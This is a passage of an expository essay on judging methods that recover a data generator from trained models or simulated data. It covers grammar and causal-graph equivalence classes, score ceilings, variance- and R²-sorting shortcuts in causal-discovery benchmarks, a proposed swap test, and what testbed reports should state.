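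Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest *perplexity* any model could reach. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts each token, and for ordinary text nobody knows the minimum. For models that fill in a missing word, they had to derive a new formula:

P(word | rest of sentence) = Σ_j P(j | rest of sentence) × P(word | j)

Here j runs over the nonterminals that could sit directly above the gap. An equivalent grammar might have different nonterminals and different terms in the sum, but the total would be the same. The distance between a model's perplexity and the minimum is therefore a fair score no matter which of the equivalent grammars produced the data. Jumelet and Zuidema found that this distance differed greatly between architectures and between training objectives.

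They also propose using the grammar's rules as a gold standard for interpretability methods, which is a much stronger demand. The grammar's 718 nonterminals came from a procedure that repeatedly split the treebank's 96 original symbols whenever this improved the fit. The sampled strings may not determine those splits, so if a method fails to find one of them in a trained model, the method may not be at fault.

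Causal testbeds can use the same kind of test. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) sample records from a known causal model, have a language model write them up, and check that the results preserve the conditional independences of the causal model's graph. Data from any of the four chains would pass that check, so passing is evidence only about the equivalence class.

This target has a weakness, which is that the experimenter chooses the questions. A test with only easy questions can hide a failure, as when Vafa and colleagues' models almost always made legal moves without tracking the state. An experimenter who writes the answer key from the planted graph alone may also include questions whose answers differ between graphs in the class. For example, the answer to "Does setting B change A?" is "no" in the planted chain A → B → C → D and "yes" in the other three graphs in the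 class.

### Sets, probabilities and abstention

The last target requires the extractor to report what it can't determine. For the chain, a perfect answer lists the four graphs, or gives each a probability of 25%. From those probabilities, it follows that setting B to 1 has a 75% chance of raising the probability that A is 1 to 0.9, and a 25% chance of leaving it at 0.5.

If an extractor returns a set of graphs, its score needs a penalty for size, because a list of all 543 DAGs on four variables always contains the planted one. If it returns probabilities, the scoring rule should give the best expected score for reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score does this by summing the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for the planted graph, 0 for the others), so lower is better. An extractor that gives each of the four chains 25% always scores 0.75. An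 extractor that gives one chain 100% scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5 if it is right a quarter of the time.

An experimenter who wants extractors to abstain whenever the answer differs across the class has to penalize wrong answers heavily enough that guessing doesn't score better, or ask for probabilities instead. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and an abstention earns nothing. An extractor that always answers "yes" to "Does setting B change A?" earns half a point on average, more than it would by abstaining. Abstaining would score better only if a wrong answer lost more than three points.

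The causal-discovery transformer that Montagna and colleagues tested is already meant to estimate the probability of each graph given the data. They point out that if nothing restricts the mechanisms, this probability should be equal for all graphs in an equivalence class, while knowing the type of mechanism can concentrate it on one graph. But they scored the network by whether it gave the right direction. On two models with the same distribution and opposite arrows, it scored at chance, as would both an ideal network and one that had learned nothing. Scoring its output probabilities on a mixture of identifiable and unidentifiable datasets would distinguish these two kinds of network.

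Unlike sets, probabilities over the class depend on how often the experimenter plants each member. An extractor that has learned these frequencies from one testbed may be badly wrong about generators from anywhere else.

### Scores above the ceiling

If an extractor beats the ceiling, the likely explanation is something other than its skill. One exact match on the chain means little, since a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. But if the experimenter plants a randomly chosen member in each of 20 runs, guessing would get five right on average, and 12 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. A score of 12 is therefore probably due to the labels, the scoring or an unintended feature of the simulated data.

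Reisach and colleagues found such a feature in the data that much of the field was using. For example, suppose that in a continuous version of the chain, A has variance 1 and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The variances of A, B, C and D are then 1, 2, 3 and 4, so sorting the columns by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning.

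The reversed chain can produce exactly the same data, but only if D has variance 4 and the weights and noise variances are both 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5, in that order. An experimenter who draws all weights from one distribution and all noise variances from another is unlikely to produce this pattern. Equivalent graphs therefore aren't equally likely once we have seen the data, so the 25% ceiling no longer applies.

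To measure the effect, Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance (ties count half). It is 1 when sorting by variance gives a correct causal order and 0.5 when the variances are uninformative. In their linear simulations, with typical settings from the literature, varsortability averaged above 0.94. They then built a deliberately simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each from the ones before it. The baseline did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimisation, even with Gaussian noise of unequal variances, where the graph shouldn't be identifiable.

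When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, those algorithms recovered neither the true DAG nor its equivalence class. So the original scores were not evidence that the algorithms could find even the equivalence class, which the observations do determine. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, which suggests that success in the simulations wouldn't carry over.

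Many researchers responded by standardising their simulated data, but this removes only part of the clue. In the continuous chain, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B, 0.82 between B and C, and 0.87 between C and D, and rescaling doesn't change these values. They rise along the causal order because each variable inherits more variance than the one before while the noise stays the same size. The 2021 paper gives a rule that picks the direction in which the correlations rise, and on standardised data this rule tells a chain from its reverse more than half the time.

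Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, developed this into a second baseline that sorts variables by R², the share of each variable's variance that the other variables can explain. For A, B, C and D in the continuous chain, R² is 0.5, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.75. Sorting by these values correctly puts A first but wrongly puts C last. The resulting order agrees with the causal order on 75% of the directed paths, counting the tie between B and D as half.

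The researchers simulated 1,000 linear models with 20 variables each, using Gaussian noise of unequal variances, and standardised the data. They compared the new baseline with PC and FGES, two established algorithms that return CPDAGs, and again gave the plain lines their true directions. On the half of the graphs that had a few highly connected variables, the baseline did better than both algorithms except where R² was least informative. On the other half, whose edges were spread evenly, it beat PC and matched or exceeded FGES only when R² revealed the order almost perfectly.

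It is less clear whether real data contain this clue. In the protein dataset, the R² order agreed with the causal order on 82% of paths, taking the experts' consensus graph as the truth. But no algorithm did well when graphs were scored by how many effects of one variable on another they would get wrong. The average was 43.7 for PC, 48.1 for the R² baseline and 52.6 for a random order, while a graph with no arrows scored 53. One dataset with 11 variables is too little evidence to show how common the pattern is.

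Reisach and colleagues argue that standardising is a superficial fix because it leaves patterns like this one in place. It can also make later variables almost exact functions of their causes, which is unusual for noisy data. They recommend reporting how well R² reveals the causal order in each benchmark and including their baseline. Roy and Karmakar included a sort-and-regress baseline in 2026, and on raw data with up to 20 variables it still made fewer errors than two classical algorithms.

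### The swap test

To check whether a recovery came from the model, researchers can keep the same training data and trained model, declare a different member of the class to be the truth, and repeat every later step that uses the truth, such as fitting a probe, tuning the extractor or scoring its answer. This *swap test* requires no retraining. It is not an established procedure, but follows from the argument about weights. The data could equally well have come from the other member, so the weights suit it just as well.

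Suppose an experimenter declares A → B → C → D to be the true graph, and an extractor returns that graph. The experimenter then declares A ← B ← C ← D to be the true graph instead.

If the extractor's answer changes to match the new declaration, its information about direction came from the declaration. This would happen with a probe trained on planted labels, because the experimenter would train it on the new labels. It would also happen with the rule that gives plain lines their true directions.

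If the extractor gives the same answer after the experimenter declares a different member of the class correct, that answer is now wrong, and it was produced by the data, the weights and the extractor's own biases. Across all four declarations, the answer is right once. The first success therefore shows that the extractor found the right class and happened to pick the same member as the experimenter.

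Clues like the rising variances require a further test on new data, because the swap test keeps the data that contain them. The experimenter can generate the new data from the reversed chain, first with weights that reproduce the old distribution and then with freshly drawn weights and noise. In the first case, sorting by variance still gives A, B, C, D and gets every arrow wrong. In the second, the variances will usually rise from D to A, so sorting will be right again. An extractor that succeeds only with the fresh parameters is relying on how the experimenter draws them.

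If an extractor's answer stays the same but its score changes when a different member of the equivalence class is declared true, the score depends on something the data can't determine. Comparing CPDAGs avoids this problem, as does asking only questions that have the same answer for every member of the class.

### Is it fair to demand the exact generator?

An extractor that stops at the equivalence class may have made no error and still be of little use. People who want to act on a causal model need to know how setting B will affect A, and they can't learn that from A – B – C – D. People who want to know how the data arose have the same problem, because the class contains four mechanisms that contradict one another.

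If the existing data don't determine the exact graph, someone who needs it has to collect data that do. If the training data include an experiment that randomises B, the responses of A and C distinguish all the chains except A ← B ← C → D and A ← B ← C ← D, and the ceiling on exact match rises from 25% to 75%. Randomising B and D independently in one experiment raises it to 100%, because each of the three arrows then joins a randomised variable to one that isn't. With such data, it is reasonable to require the exact graph.

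A more interesting defence is that training and the world may share a preference for simplicity. Simplicity can't distinguish the four graphs in the first testbed, since each has three arrows and needs seven probabilities. In the continuous version, the planted chain's weights and noise variances all equal 1, which makes them simpler than the values the reversed chain needs, so an extractor biased toward simple numbers would recover the planted chain.

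Whether an extractor deserves credit for using a regularity in simulated data depends on whether real causal systems share that regularity. Reisach and colleagues accept that if variances in real data carry information about causal order, methods should use it. But simulations can't show that real variances carry this information, because simulated data contain whatever regularities the experimenter put there. If researchers rank extractors by exact match on such data, they will select the ones that have learned the simulator's regularities.

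Recovering the class is therefore the better default test of an extractor. Exact match is also worth reporting when the experimenter states the odds of planting each member and has some reason to think real generators follow similar odds. Otherwise, success in identifying the exact member reflects the experimenter's choice of what to plant and shouldn't count as recovery.

### What a testbed report should state

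Readers can interpret a recovery score only if they know what else the data would have allowed. For the first chain testbed, a report could supply this as follows, with an invented number of rows:

| What to state | For the chain |
|---|---|
| Candidate generators | All faithful DAGs on four yes-or-no variables, with no hidden causes |
| Data and other information | 100,000 rows of observations; column order and names assigned at random in each run; no interventions or graph labels |
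| Equivalence class and odds | Four graphs, each planted 25% of the time with the same joint distribution |
| Best possible scores | 25% for the exact graph, 67% for arrow directions, 100% for the CPDAG |
| Fit of the trained model | Its average loss, compared with the minimum of 2.41 bits per row |
| Treatment of ambiguity | Plain lines stay plain; the report counts abstentions and wrong answers separately |
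| Baselines | Always naming the same graph; sorting by variance and by R²; running the extractor on an untrained network |
| Results | Scores for each planted member, and the outcome of the swap test |

All four graphs have the same minimum loss in the table, one bit for the coin toss plus about 0.47 bits for each of the three noisy copies.

The experimenter often can't list every grammar equivalent to the original, and no known method can always confirm that two PCFGs are equivalent. But the experimenter can usually construct one equivalent grammar, for example by regrouping the symbols of a three-symbol rule. If each of the two grammars is used to generate the data equally often, the experimenter can report that no extractor given only strings could identify the true one more than half the time.
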